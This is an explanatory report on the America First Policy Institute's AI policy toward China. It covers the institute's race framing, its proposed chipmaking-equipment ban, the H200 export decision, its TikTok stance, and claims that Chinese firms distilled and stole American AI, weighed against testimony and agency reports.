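# The America First Policy Institute on AI Competition with China and Technology Security

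## What is AFPI, and why does it call AI a race with China?

The America First Policy Institute (AFPI) is a conservative think tank in Washington that writes policy for the movement around President Donald Trump. Three officials from Trump's first administration, Brooke Rollins, Linda McMahon and Larry Kudlow, launched it in 2021 to keep promoting his ideas after he left office. It hired former Trump staff, published policy papers and, according to Axios' *America First Policy Institute's "100-year plan" for Trumpism* (2025), became something of an administration in waiting. When Trump returned to power in 2025, Rollins became Agriculture Secretary, McMahon Education Secretary, and another AFPI alumna, Pam Bondi, Attorney General. Greg Sindelar replaced Rollins as interim president. Chad Wolf, once Trump's acting Homeland Security Secretary and now a senior executive at AFPI, told Axios that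 the institute provides outside support now that the movement is in government. Some of the officials AFPI hopes to persuade with its advice on AI are therefore former colleagues.

### The people and the money

AFPI may have worked on AI policy before it had an AI team. In July 2024, The Washington Post's *Trump Allies Draft AI Order to Launch ‘Manhattan Projects’ for Defense* (2024) described a draft executive order that would have started a series of "Manhattan Projects" in military technology, ordered an immediate review of AI regulations and set up industry-led agencies to evaluate AI models. The newspaper had seen the draft, but it relied on one anonymous source for the claim that AFPI employees were involved. AFPI's spokeswoman, Hilton Beckham, replied that the draft did not represent the institute's official position and was an example of the thousands of policy ideas it receives each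 month. Her reply did not deny that staff worked on the draft, but a single unnamed source is weak evidence, and AFPI's role remains unconfirmed.

AFPI formed its formal AI team in October 2025. America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Launches Artificial Intelligence Team* (2025) introduced Chris Stewart, a former congressman from Utah, as chair and Yusuf Mahmood as policy director. It also introduced Dean Ball, who had advised on AI at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy under Trump. The release calls Ball a visiting fellow in one paragraph and a senior fellow in another. The chair has since changed, and by September 15, 2026, AFPI was issuing statements from Michael Faulkender as Chair of AI and Emerging Technology. According to America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Announces Michael Faulkender as Chief Economist*, Faulkender is a finance professor at the University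 of Maryland and served as an assistant secretary of the Treasury from 2019 to 2021. Mahmood does much of the detailed writing and testifying. He graduated from Harvard Law School in 2025, after working part-time on energy deregulation for AI at the research organisation RAND and clerking in the office of Republican Senator Todd Young.

In November 2025, the America First Policy Institute (2025) announced "Winning the AI Race", a three-year, $10 million initiative. AFPI called it the conservative movement's most significant investment in AI policy. AFPI did not name the funders in the announcement.

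### The America First AI Agenda

On the same day, AFPI published its founding document on the subject, the *America First AI Agenda* (2025). In it, AFPI positions itself between two approaches that it calls failing.

AFPI opposes both heavy regulation of AI and acceleration without guardrails. It blames the environmental movement for ending American dominance in nuclear energy in the 1970s, though it cites no source for that history, and expects the same kind of opposition to stifle AI. It calls acceleration without guardrails "blind optimism" and worries about sexualised chatbots marketed to children, political bias against conservatives, large-scale job losses, and a "transhumanist" future that rejects human nature. AFPI also argues that guardrails would help the US compete, because Americans will not adopt AI widely until they trust it, and the country cannot lead without wide adoption.

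Four principles follow. "American Leadership" covers the industrial programme, and "Human Dignity" covers children, workers and political bias. "American Security" covers foreign theft, hostile foreign AI and biological weapons. "Government Efficiency and Readiness" covers the government's own use and understanding of AI.

Much of this matches the Trump administration's own policy. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan*, published four months earlier, also opens by describing a race, for "global dominance", and calls for faster permits, more electricity, domestic chip factories and open models. Although AFPI warns against onerous rules, it proposes several requirements for companies. It goes further than the White House on child safety, which has no heading of its own in the plan. AFPI would require age checks for chatbots and app stores, and make companies report dangerous conversations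 with minors to parents and the government. It would also "require or incentivize" companies to publish the value judgements they build into their models, along with significant security incidents.

AFPI's domestic programme starts with electricity, because developers need exponentially growing amounts of compute (the computing power, mostly from specialised chips, used to train and run AI models), and the data centres that supply it need power. AFPI wants a new "Gold Permit" to replace every federal permitting requirement for high-priority infrastructure, and the repeal of state laws that impose similar reviews. To protect households from higher bills, it would give faster permits to developers who build their own power supply. It would also give faster grid connections to data centres that join voluntary programmes to adjust their electricity demand. AFPI also proposes an emergency reserve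 of transformers and gas turbines, the parts a damaged grid would need first.

AFPI says the United States depends completely on Taiwan and other foreign countries to manufacture its chips. It proposes steering existing federal funds and public-private partnerships toward American factories, and encouraging American firms that only design chips to have them made there. It also proposes a global ban on selling China key chipmaking equipment. This is an export control, a legal rule that forbids or licenses the sale of certain goods or technology to certain countries or buyers. AFPI gives no cost, date or production target for the factory plan, and promises detailed implementation plans later.

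AFPI also wants to get the technology used. It favours open-source and open-weight AI. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone can copy, run and adapt it. AFPI would give developers of open-source and open-weight models priority for computing time under a federal research programme, so that small firms can compete with large ones. It would also fund research into making AI systems in high-security settings reliably follow a commander's intent.

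In March 2026, AFPI's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* made the plans for government itself more specific. It notes that federal pay is capped at about $250,000, while the median software engineer at an AI company earns over $500,000. Among other measures, AFPI proposes $50 million to help agencies pay technical fellows and a reserve corps of experts who would keep their private jobs. It also wants Congress to establish in law the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that tests AI models. *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology* (Mahmood, 2026) reported that CAISI had received $30 million in total since 2023 and had 20 to 30 full-time staff, and suggested that Congress give it $50 million to $100 million a year.

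### The race framing, step by step

AFPI's programme rests on the claim that the United States and China are in a race to develop AI, and that the winner will gain lasting economic and military power. AFPI does not set the argument out in order, but its texts contain four steps: AI will decide which nations are powerful, China aims to lead in AI by 2030, dependence on Chinese AI would be intolerable, and America must therefore stay ahead.

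AFPI offers a good deal of evidence for its claim about national power, but most of it shows only that AI was improving fast and attracting enormous investment. The Agenda cites AI systems that reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Math Olympiad and produced leukemia research that held up in experiments. It adds that AI investment contributed more than a percentage point to American economic growth in the first half of 2025. These facts do not show that whoever leads in AI will stay on top. The growth figure measures what companies spent on building, which is little guide to what the finished systems will earn.

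AFPI's comparison with electricity is awkward for the same reason, since the gains from electricity went to countries that wired their factories and homes, wherever the generator was invented. AFPI partly concedes this when it writes that having the best AI is meaningless without wide adoption. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from CNAS, a Washington think tank on security policy, makes the same point about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that performs at human level across a wide variety of tasks. A state that built AGI would still have to turn it into wealth and military strength at a lower cost than the alternatives, and might sometimes fail. AFPI's argument assumes, perhaps reasonably, that the winner would gain lasting power.

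The 2030 date is better supported. Mahmood told the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party in April 2026 that the party hopes for world dominance in AI by then. He cited the US intelligence agencies' annual threat assessment, which the Director of National Intelligence had presented to Congress four weeks earlier. In *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to HPSCI*, Gabbard (2026) said that China "aims to displace the US as the global AI leader by 2030". Mahmood's paraphrase slightly overstates this, since dominance is a stronger word than leadership, but the ambition and the date match.

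Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, who testified at the same hearing as Mahmood, gave a different account of what Beijing wants from AI. In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Chan (2026) says Chinese policymakers want a general-purpose technology that will speed up manufacturing, health care, research, education and government services, and are not trying to achieve AGI. National programmes from the 2017 AI plan to the recent "AI Plus" initiative fit that goal, and so does the spending. Alibaba, one of China's largest AI companies, planned to invest over $53 billion in AI across three years, while four American companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone. Beijing has also made robots and other physical uses of AI a key target of a new $138 billion venture fund.

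Chan accepts that the United States and China are rivals. In his testimony, he describes several races, in efficiency, adoption and physical products as well as raw capability, and he acknowledges that some Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, talk about AGI. But if he is right, the United States could keep the best frontier models (the most capable AI models at a given time) and still lose the contests that matter most to the Chinese government.

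AFPI's texts contain two replies. The better one is that AFPI never defined the race as a race to AGI. I think this is also the reply that would come most naturally to a reader.

The Agenda speaks of leading the world in "developing and adopting" AI, and calls for a national robotics strategy and American technical standards abroad. AFPI already wants to win most of the races Chan describes.

In the other reply, Mahmood argues that if the party falls short of its 2030 goal, it could pool China's scattered chips and researchers under state control, which would tie AI development more closely to the military and the intelligence services. He lists as early steps subsidies that cover up to half the power costs of large data centres, vouchers that give businesses computing time in state-run facilities, and the state's majority stake in the chipmaker SMIC. The warning is plausible, but the evidence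 fits Chan's account at least as well, because giving computing vouchers to ordinary businesses spreads AI through the economy, which is what Chan says the government wants.

Other evidence suggests that Chan's denial is too sweeping. SCSP's *AGI Memo* (2025), from an American group that studies technology competition, identifies two Chinese national programmes that openly aim to achieve AGI, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence. By August 2026 CNAS judged that AGI was becoming a higher priority for Beijing, though it was not the guiding goal that it is in Silicon Valley and might never become one. On that reading, China is competing hard with the United States, but the two countries' goals only partly overlap.

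The step about dependence has the least support. AFPI warns in the Agenda that if China leads, America could become "completely dependent" on the Chinese Communist Party for AI systems crucial to its economy and security, but it offers no evidence for this. Mahmood puts Chinese frontier models about seven months behind American ones, yet Chinese companies build their own models and supply them to the world, so a country can trail in AI without having to buy from the leader.

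Partial dependence is easier to imagine, and it would come through price. Chan reports that Chinese models have overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and that Airbnb's customer service agent relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen. This happened while America led at the frontier, so it supports AFPI's case for open American models better than it supports the claim that falling behind means total reliance on Beijing. AFPI's argument that such reliance would be intolerable is based on values, and it points to censorship, mass surveillance and authoritarian power.

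AFPI maintains that America must stay ahead, but its account of how urgent this is has shifted. In November 2025 the Agenda described China as forging ahead while regulation held America back. Five months later Mahmood told Congress that China's "ambitions outstrip its abilities" and that all Chinese organisations together owned about a fifth as much AI computing power as Google alone. He argued that China was still a threat because it must increasingly compete through illegitimate means, so AFPI's case for urgency depends heavily on its claims about theft. The Agenda does not address the safety argument that competition pushes developers to cut precautions and so raises the risk of disaster for everyone. It also does not say how large a lead would be enough or what would count as having won.

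## What would AFPI keep from China and from Chinese companies?

AFPI wants to stop China from buying the machines that make advanced chips, but its main AI documents set no limit on selling China the chips themselves. In 2023 it called on the United States to ban TikTok or force its sale, which is its toughest demand about a Chinese company. The Agenda makes no such demand about Chinese AI models.

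### Chipmaking machines

The global equipment ban proposed in the America First Policy Institute's November 2025 Agenda would apply to equipment for making advanced logic chips, which do the calculating, and memory chips, which hold the data. It would cover key subsystems as well as whole machines.

Very few companies build these machines. The most important machines are for lithography, which uses light to print circuit patterns onto silicon wafers. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced type, which uses extreme ultraviolet light. The first Trump administration began working with the Netherlands in 2018 to keep those machines out of China, according to CNAS (2026). Chinese factories rely instead on an older type that uses deep ultraviolet light. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that favours tighter controls, points out that these older machines also come from a small group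 of American and allied companies, whose engineers must service them constantly. Because lithography machines don't work for long without service, governments can control them more easily than chips, which keep working without their maker's help even after being smuggled.

The two kinds of ban also take effect at different speeds. Chips add to China's compute as soon as they are installed, while chipmaking equipment adds to it only once a factory is running, and then produces chips for years. An equipment ban therefore does little to limit the AI that Chinese companies can train this year, but it limits what they could train later on chips made in China.

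AFPI gives a commercial reason for its ban as well as a strategic one. The Agenda says the ban aims to prevent China from "indigenizing" chip manufacturing, and also presents it as a way to promote exports of the American AI "stack", the chips, software and models that American firms sell together. It does not explain how the ban would promote exports. Presumably, if China cannot make good chips, it will have none to sell to other countries, and they will buy American ones instead.

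Making the controls global would be difficult. Washington can forbid American companies to sell, but ASML is Dutch and Tokyo Electron, another large supplier, is Japanese. FDD Action says that the Netherlands and Japan have not fully matched American controls, and that Chinese chipmakers have used the gap to import hundreds of older lithography machines. The Agenda does not explain how the United States would get its allies to match its controls.

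Five months after the Agenda appeared, members of Congress proposed a way to do this in the MATCH Act. They introduced the bill in the House on April 2, 2026, and the Foreign Affairs Committee advanced it on April 22, according to AIP's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026* (2026). According to CNAS, the bill would restrict equipment that includes tools for deep ultraviolet immersion lithography and cryogenic etching, which carves circuits at very low temperatures. As introduced, it would also cut off five Chinese chipmakers, including SMIC and Huawei, from imports, servicing and technical support.

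The bill would give allies 150 days to adopt similar restrictions, after which the United States would act alone, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China's Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology*. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill, says Washington would then use the foreign direct product rule, which applies American export law to goods that foreign companies make with American technology. It also praises the bill for replacing lists of banned firms with controls on the whole country, since a listed firm can buy through a front company.

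AFPI's proposal and the MATCH Act have the same aim, although AFPI does not appear to have endorsed the bill. The Agenda does not mention servicing. FDD Action treats servicing as central, arguing that without it, Huawei's existing machines could become obsolete within a few years.

That forecast now looks optimistic. In *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, Faisal (2026) reports that negotiators softened the servicing rule, so that companies such as ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines in China. The effect would depend on how often the Commerce Department granted it. ASML has a lot to lose, since it expects about 20% of this year's revenue to come from China.

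The bill is close to becoming law but has not passed. In July 2026 lawmakers moved to add it and two measures on finished chips to the annual defence bill, and Beijing objected, Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reports that Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, first signalled his support for the chip bills on December 3. Faisal writes that Scott's was the last approval the three measures needed to go into the package.

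### Finished chips and the H200

The dispute over finished chips has centred on Nvidia's H200. Nvidia designs most of the chips that American companies use to train AI, and the H200 was its best chip before the current Blackwell generation. On December 8, 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China if 25% of the proceeds went to the United States. ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) reports that Trump called the payment a tariff. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so the administration planned to collect the money as an import tax when the chips arrived from Taiwan for testing in the United States, before they went on to China.

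How much this gave away depends on whether the H200 is compared with China's chips or with Nvidia's best. A speaker at a December 2025 Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) briefing said the H200 was six times better than the best chip then available to China, and that China did not plan to make an equivalent for two years. ITIF (2025), a technology think tank that supported the sale, replied to critics that the H200 was not Nvidia's most advanced chip. Both points are true, so the sale would have left the United States ahead, but by a smaller margin.

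On January 13, 2026, the Commerce Department put the decision into a rule. The department had previously presumed it would refuse licences for such chips, but it now reviews each application on its merits, according to BISI's *Trump Reverses US AI Chip Export Policy to China*. The rule also covers comparable chips from AMD. It caps sales to China at half the number sold to American customers, and Nvidia must certify that enough H200s are available in the United States before it ships any to China. Chinese buyers must also show that they have adequate security procedures and may not use the chips for military purposes, according to BusinessWorld's *Trump's greenlight for Nvidia AI chips to China draws fire from lawmakers*.

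Critics doubted that these conditions would hold. In a January analysis, CNAS (2026) called the safeguards almost entirely unenforceable and noted that the administration could change the rule at any time. The cap was also high. IAPS's *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s* estimated it at the equivalent of 900,000 H200s, or about two years of Chinese production, although the production estimates it cites imply a range of one and a half to four years.

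Beijing has held sales down far more than the cap has. *Why Nvidia is a war over "America First"* (Croucher, 2026) reports that Nvidia told investors China had restricted purchases Washington had approved, and that H200 shipments to China came to under 1% of Nvidia's data centre revenue in the latest quarter it had reported by mid-November. Faisal reports that Nvidia has since stopped selling licensed H200s, though it made $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in China last quarter. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2026) argues that even small H200 shipments matter because the Chinese military may use each chip directly. This is a reason for caution, but not evidence that the military has received any.

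Other chips reach China illegally. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged to Scott's committee on December 3 that smugglers are bringing in computers containing Nvidia chips. Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia processors, strongly denies accusations that it passed some to blacklisted Chinese buyers. *U.S. to Clamp Down On AI Chip Loophole* (Wang, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department issued a new rule in November that lets its secretary, Howard Lutnick, decide which buyers need more safeguards.

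AFPI has said little about chip sales to China. The Agenda sets no limit on selling finished chips there. Mahmood's brief and testimony of April 2026, written three months after the H200 rule, say that China lacks chips but do not recommend restricting sales. AFPI's closest comment is an op-ed of September 4, 2026, republished from The Hill. *Europe's digital agenda is a gift to China* (Caro, 2026) begins, "Powerful AI chips are moving into China again." Caro wants the United States and Europe to keep China's AI companies behind America's, but the op-ed mainly criticizes European regulation of American technology firms.

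In these documents, AFPI neither supports nor opposes the H200 decision or the bills that would restrict chip sales, though it may have taken a position elsewhere. It is silent possibly because Trump made the decision himself and AFPI is close to him. But other conservative groups were willing to disagree with the president. Before the decision, The Daily Signal, a conservative news outlet, published an appeal to Trump to refuse H200 sales. Heritage Action, the campaigning arm of the Heritage Foundation, is urging supporters to back the MATCH Act and both chip bills that Scott approved.

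### The conservative argument over selling

AFPI has stayed out of a dispute that divides Trump's cabinet. Croucher describes two camps, one around Lutnick and one around Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and both claim to put America first.

Lutnick's camp wants China to depend on American technology. In July 2025 Lutnick said Washington should sell enough for Chinese developers to "get addicted to the American technology stack", while keeping the best chips at home. A Chinese company that builds on Nvidia's hardware pays an American company, trains its engineers on American tools, and finds it hard to switch. Digital Liberty's *Why the GAIN Act Is a Net Loss for U.S. Technology* makes the revenue argument for free-market conservatives, saying that chipmakers need foreign sales to pay for research. It also appeals to a goal set by Trump and David Sacks, then the White House AI czar, of getting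 the world to build AI on American chips.

Huang adds that refusing to sell helps Nvidia's Chinese competitors. He said in 2025 that export controls had cut Nvidia's share of the Chinese market from almost 95% to 50%. Nvidia has an obvious interest in this argument, but others make it too. After the Megaspeed allegations, Castro (2026) warned in *Don't Let China's Espionage Become America's Own Goal* that sweeping new restrictions could weaken American chip companies, and recommended targeted enforcement instead.

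Bessent's camp thinks chips are too valuable to sell to a rival. American Compass' *Protecting American AI Dominance from China's Globalization Playbook* calls for the United States to ban all sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and describes this as an "unequivocal America First framework". David Feith of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, explained the reasoning to the Senate Banking Committee in June 2026, accepting that China has excellent engineers, abundant energy and a determined government, but arguing that compute will probably decide the contest (Feith 2026). Feith says that Nvidia's leading chips are five to eight times more powerful than China's best, and that export controls are helping to widen the gap.

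The two camps disagree most about whether Washington could control the dependence it created. So far Beijing has resisted becoming dependent. After Lutnick's remark about addiction, Chinese regulators pressed technology companies to stop ordering the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip that Washington had just allowed back into China. ITIF reports that the Chinese government then banned its firms from buying Nvidia products in September 2025. ITIF takes this as proof that American bans had served China's own aim of reserving its market for Chinese chipmakers. But the Chinese ban weakens the case for selling chips at least as much as the case for restricting them. If Beijing can turn the chips away when Washington offers them, as it later did with most H200s, American sales will not create much dependence.

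Supporters of a ban also argue that Beijing will buy only what it needs while it builds its own chip industry. According to FDD, purchases of H200s ease the strain on China's leading firms and allow more time for the switch to Chinese chips.

AFPI has not joined this argument, but its equipment ban bears directly on it. If China could not get the machines to make its own advanced chips, it could no longer use American chips as a stopgap until it made its own. The ban therefore makes Lutnick's strategy more plausible, and the Agenda's talk of exporting the American stack fits that strategy well. The ban also fits the position of American Compass, which wants the same ban and another on chips. But an equipment ban cannot stop China from using an American chip to train a better model, or for military work, as soon as the chip arrives.

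Congress is now moving towards Bessent's side. In 2025 Republican Senator Jim Banks proposed the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American customers first refusal on advanced chips before companies could sell them to China (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2025). Oren Cass, the founder of American Compass, signed a letter of support published by Americans for Responsible Innovation. Nvidia lobbied against the measure with White House backing, and Congress dropped it from that year's defence bill.

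Scott approved two chip bills. The first is the AI OVERWATCH Act, which Banks also champions. In Faisal's account, it would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and stop Chinese AI companies from using them remotely in foreign data centres. It would not ban the H200 outright, but Congress would have 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. The second bill, the Chip Security Act, would require companies to track the location or inventory of advanced chips they ship abroad.

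Nvidia's public position has also shifted. In his written testimony for the December 3 hearing (*Statement of Jensen Huang*, 2026), Huang said America should always get the most advanced chips first and have more of them than any other country. Banks told him at the hearing that this sounded like the bill Nvidia had fought.

Scott opened the same hearing by describing a global AI race that will have a winner, much as AFPI does. But he concluded that if advanced chips are going to China, "that door must be slammed shut" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Huang also told the committee that America must win the AI competition, yet he has spent years arguing for sales to China, so people who believe in the race can still disagree about whether to sell the chips.

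### TikTok and Chinese money

AFPI was much more direct about TikTok, the video app owned by the Chinese company ByteDance. In January 2023 its China Policy Initiative, which predates its AI group, published a brief on the app. *Alarm Over TikTok Threat Reaches Critical Mass as Government Responds* (Savit, 2023) called for a blanket ban or a forced sale of all ownership to an American company.

Savit calls TikTok a data-harvesting weapon controlled by the Chinese Communist Party. The best evidence in the brief is ByteDance's admission in December 2022 that employees had used the app to obtain personal data about journalists, whom they tracked to find out who was leaking company documents. The brief also cites a study by the security firm Internet 2.0, which found that TikTok collected contacts, calendars and hourly location data that it did not need in order to run. Savit concludes that harvesting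 data is the only plausible purpose, but advertising is also plausible, and many American apps collect data for it. The brief shows that ByteDance gathered a lot of data and that some employees abused it, but not that the Chinese government received any.

The brief's legal judgment was better. Trump had tried to force a sale of TikTok in 2020 under emergency economic powers, and the attempt stalled in court. Savit warned that a new bill resting on the same powers might not last. In April 2024, Congress passed a separate law requiring ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business or see it banned, and the Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025. Trump then postponed enforcement several times while his administration negotiated a deal.

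In January 2026 a new joint venture took over TikTok's American operations. Oracle, the American investment firm Silver Lake and the Abu Dhabi fund MGX each took 15%, and ByteDance kept just under 20%. The deal falls short of AFPI's demand that all ownership be sold to an American company.

AFPI has not asked for similar treatment of Chinese AI models. The Agenda proposes testing foreign and domestic AI for deception and Communist Party propaganda, and sharing a report with allies on the risks of a China-dominated AI ecosystem. A practical reason to treat the models differently from TikTok is that an American company can download an open-weight Chinese model and run it on its own servers without sending data to China, whereas TikTok's users had to trust ByteDance with theirs. A model could still carry political bias or hidden flaws, and testing might catch some of these.

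The Agenda proposes no limits on Chinese investment in American AI companies or on American investment in Chinese companies, known as outbound investment. In its America First Investment Policy memorandum of February 2025, the Trump administration told officials to restrict Chinese investment in American technology, critical infrastructure and farmland, and to consider wider limits on outbound investment. In December 2025 Congress wrote outbound limits covering AI and advanced chips into law; earlier limits had rested on a presidential order. The shared "America First" slogan is not evidence that AFPI helped write the memorandum.

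## How does AFPI say China takes American AI, and does the evidence hold?

On April 16, 2026, Mahmood told the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party that Chinese companies, often with state support, were stealing American AI because they could not match it fairly. *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* (Mahmood, 2026), published the same day, made the case to AFPI's readers, often in stronger words. Both texts cover distillation, the theft of secrets and model weights, sabotage, and steps toward nationalising Chinese AI. AFPI has good evidence of distillation on a huge scale and one proven case of AI espionage. It cites no case of Chinese sabotage and has only early hints of nationalisation.

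### Distillation

Distillation means training one AI model on another's answers so that it gains some of the other's abilities. It is a standard technique, and American companies permit some uses of it. AFPI objects to Chinese developers who open fraudulent accounts, query American models in bulk and train competing models on the answers.

AFPI's central figures come from Anthropic, which reported in February 2026 that about 24,000 fraudulent accounts had generated over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Anthropic attributed over 13 million of those exchanges to the Chinese developer MiniMax. According to SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, Anthropic later attributed another 28.8 million exchanges, over about six weeks, to operators affiliated with Alibaba. That brings the total to at least 44.8 million exchanges through roughly 49,000 accounts. SCSP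 cautions that these are Anthropic's allegations and that nobody has independently verified the counts.

Mahmood gives the most attention to DeepSeek, whose R1 model startled American developers in early 2025, yet Anthropic attributes only about 150,000 exchanges to the company. The case against DeepSeek mostly concerns OpenAI's models. Mahmood notes that V3, the model on which DeepSeek built R1, often identified itself as ChatGPT, and takes this as a sign of how much OpenAI data it had absorbed. But V3 could have picked up the habit from ChatGPT answers posted across the web. Mahmood also tells the committee that DeepSeek probably created only a few thousand samples in its original attacks, which is very little compared with the trillions of tokens, or fragments of text, on which developers train frontier models.

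AFPI's best support came five months later in a joint advisory from the National Security Agency (NSA), the federal cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies accuse six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI, of extracting billions of tokens from American models. The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' development strategy, which is very close to Mahmood's claim that Chinese AI is "largely founded" on it.

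The agencies were careless with some details. They list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, dates R1 to January 2025, GPT-5 to August and Sonnet 4.5 to late September. Perhaps the agencies treated several versions of DeepSeek's models as one. The error doesn't invalidate their broader finding, but it makes the list an unreliable record of which models DeepSeek used to train R1.

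Mahmood repeatedly calls this kind of distillation illegal. It breaks the American companies' terms of service, but whether it breaks federal law is unsettled. Andrew Lohn, who leads a team on AI and cybersecurity at Georgetown University, told a congressional commission two weeks after Mahmood's testimony that such distillation may or may not violate the laws on computer fraud, copyright and economic espionage (Lohn (2026), in *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*).

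### Does the seven-month lag point to copying?

Mahmood's boldest conclusion is that copying probably explains the regular seven-month lag he reports between American and Chinese models. He argues that independent innovation would be very unlikely to produce such a regular lag. In the cycle he describes, an American company releases a model, Chinese developers query it in bulk, and their own version follows a few months later. In the brief, he adds that America's lead might be far larger without distillation.

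The lag is less regular than this suggests. Seven months is Epoch's average since 2023, and the gap ranged from four to 14 months over that period. In the brief, Mahmood claims a steady lag only since early 2025, but the gap changed in that period too. SCSP tracks it on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from more than 50 benchmarks into one score. SCSP's approximate figures put the leading Chinese models about three points behind in January 2025 and about nine points behind that November.

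A steady lag also doesn't require copying. Suppose compute grows fivefold every year in both countries, and Chinese developers always have a fifth as much as the Americans. The Chinese developers would then reach each American level of compute one year later, without seeing an American model. Published research would have a similar effect, since a paper that shows which methods work saves followers from repeating the failed experiments.

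Chan (2026) made a version of this argument at the same hearing. He called the distillation campaigns serious but said they could improve models only to a limited extent. Chinese developers had also found real ways to save compute. DeepSeek, for example, designed a form of attention, the mechanism a model uses to relate parts of a text to each other, that needs less compute, and its rival Z.ai adopted it. Chan said China is close behind the United States in AI because of a mix of efficiency, smuggled chips, computing power rented abroad, distillation and other factors.

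None of this rules out distillation. If a shortage of compute alone implied a lag of a year, copying would be an obvious possible explanation for the shorter actual lag, but so would good engineering. SCSP points out that benchmark scores cannot distinguish between the two.

The seven-month figure is also becoming outdated. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. This is a reasonable proxy for the gap between China and America because, as Lohn notes, Chinese companies have taken the lead among open models.

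Then in July, Moonshot released Kimi K3, which beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in tests of front-end coding, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). SCSP gives Fable 5 a score of 163 on Epoch AI's index and Kimi K3 a score of 158. Epoch AI found that after the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the frontier advanced by about 14 points a year. At that pace, the five-point gap is a little over four months of progress.

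Other measures give very different results. Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance* (2026) reports that Stanford's 2026 AI Index put the performance gap between the top American and Chinese models at 2.7%. But on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of expert mathematics, Kimi K3 scored about 39% while some American models came close to 90%, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code*. The blogger thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, guessed that the model was about six months behind overall and called it "somewhat distilled".

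The three agencies say Moonshot used a significant amount of Fable 5 data to train Kimi K3. Fable 5 came out in June and Kimi K3 in mid-July. Kimi K3 is so large that Moonshot must have built most of it before Fable 5's release, so the data probably shaped only the last stages of training.

A better test of Mahmood's inference is whether Chinese developers slow down when distillation gets harder, and something like this test has begun. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Z.AI missed its planned November release of a new flagship model. One person familiar with the matter partly blamed increasingly effective American safeguards against distillation. If copying made little difference, blocking it should not have caused a delay.

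But a Commerce Department rule that took effect on November 19 complicates the test by restricting Chinese companies' access to American chips in foreign data centres. The same person said this could push the release into 2027. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing. Z.AI has released a smaller model with a new design, which it says performs as well as models about three to four times the size. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that Chinese models could end up as much as nine months behind. That would fit AFPI's account and an account based on compute equally well.

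Distillation has probably helped Chinese companies stay close, but no one has shown by how much. Mahmood acknowledged to the committee that the effect is hard to estimate, which is easier to defend than his argument based on the lag.

### Stolen secrets and model weights

AFPI's main evidence of outright theft is the case of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer. In January 2026 a federal jury convicted him on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. According to Mahmood, Ding took more than two thousand pages in 2022 and 2023, including information on how Google runs its AI data centres, and intended them to benefit China's national AI programme.

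The case proves that an insider at a leading American company could take valuable secrets. Mahmood does not show that anyone in China built anything with them. His two accounts also differ on the role of Chinese intelligence. The testimony says an encounter with intelligence officers "sparked" the thefts, while the brief says Ding was convicted of collaborating with them.

Mahmood considers the theft of model weights an even more urgent problem, because a thief can use them at once. He cites no proven case of it. He relies on a report by the consultancy Gladstone AI, in which unnamed insiders say they believe that foreign states regularly steal frontier weights. He also cites a Chinese hacking group that sent deceptive emails to OpenAI's staff, but he does not say that the group gained access to the company's systems. He calls the group "Diplomatic Specter" in the testimony and "SweetSpecter"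 in the brief.

The insiders may be right, since a theft could go unnoticed for a long time. But if Chinese companies had regular access to stolen weights, they would have little need to open thousands of fake accounts and ask millions of questions. Chinese intelligence might be keeping stolen models to itself, but that would explain less of Chinese companies' progress.

China may also become more tempted to steal American AI. Lohn says its reasons for doing so were limited until recently, partly because Beijing has preferred cheap, widely used models to the most advanced ones. Now the leading American models offer an advantage in hacking. In April, Anthropic was withholding its Mythos model from general release, so China would have had to steal the model to learn what it could do.

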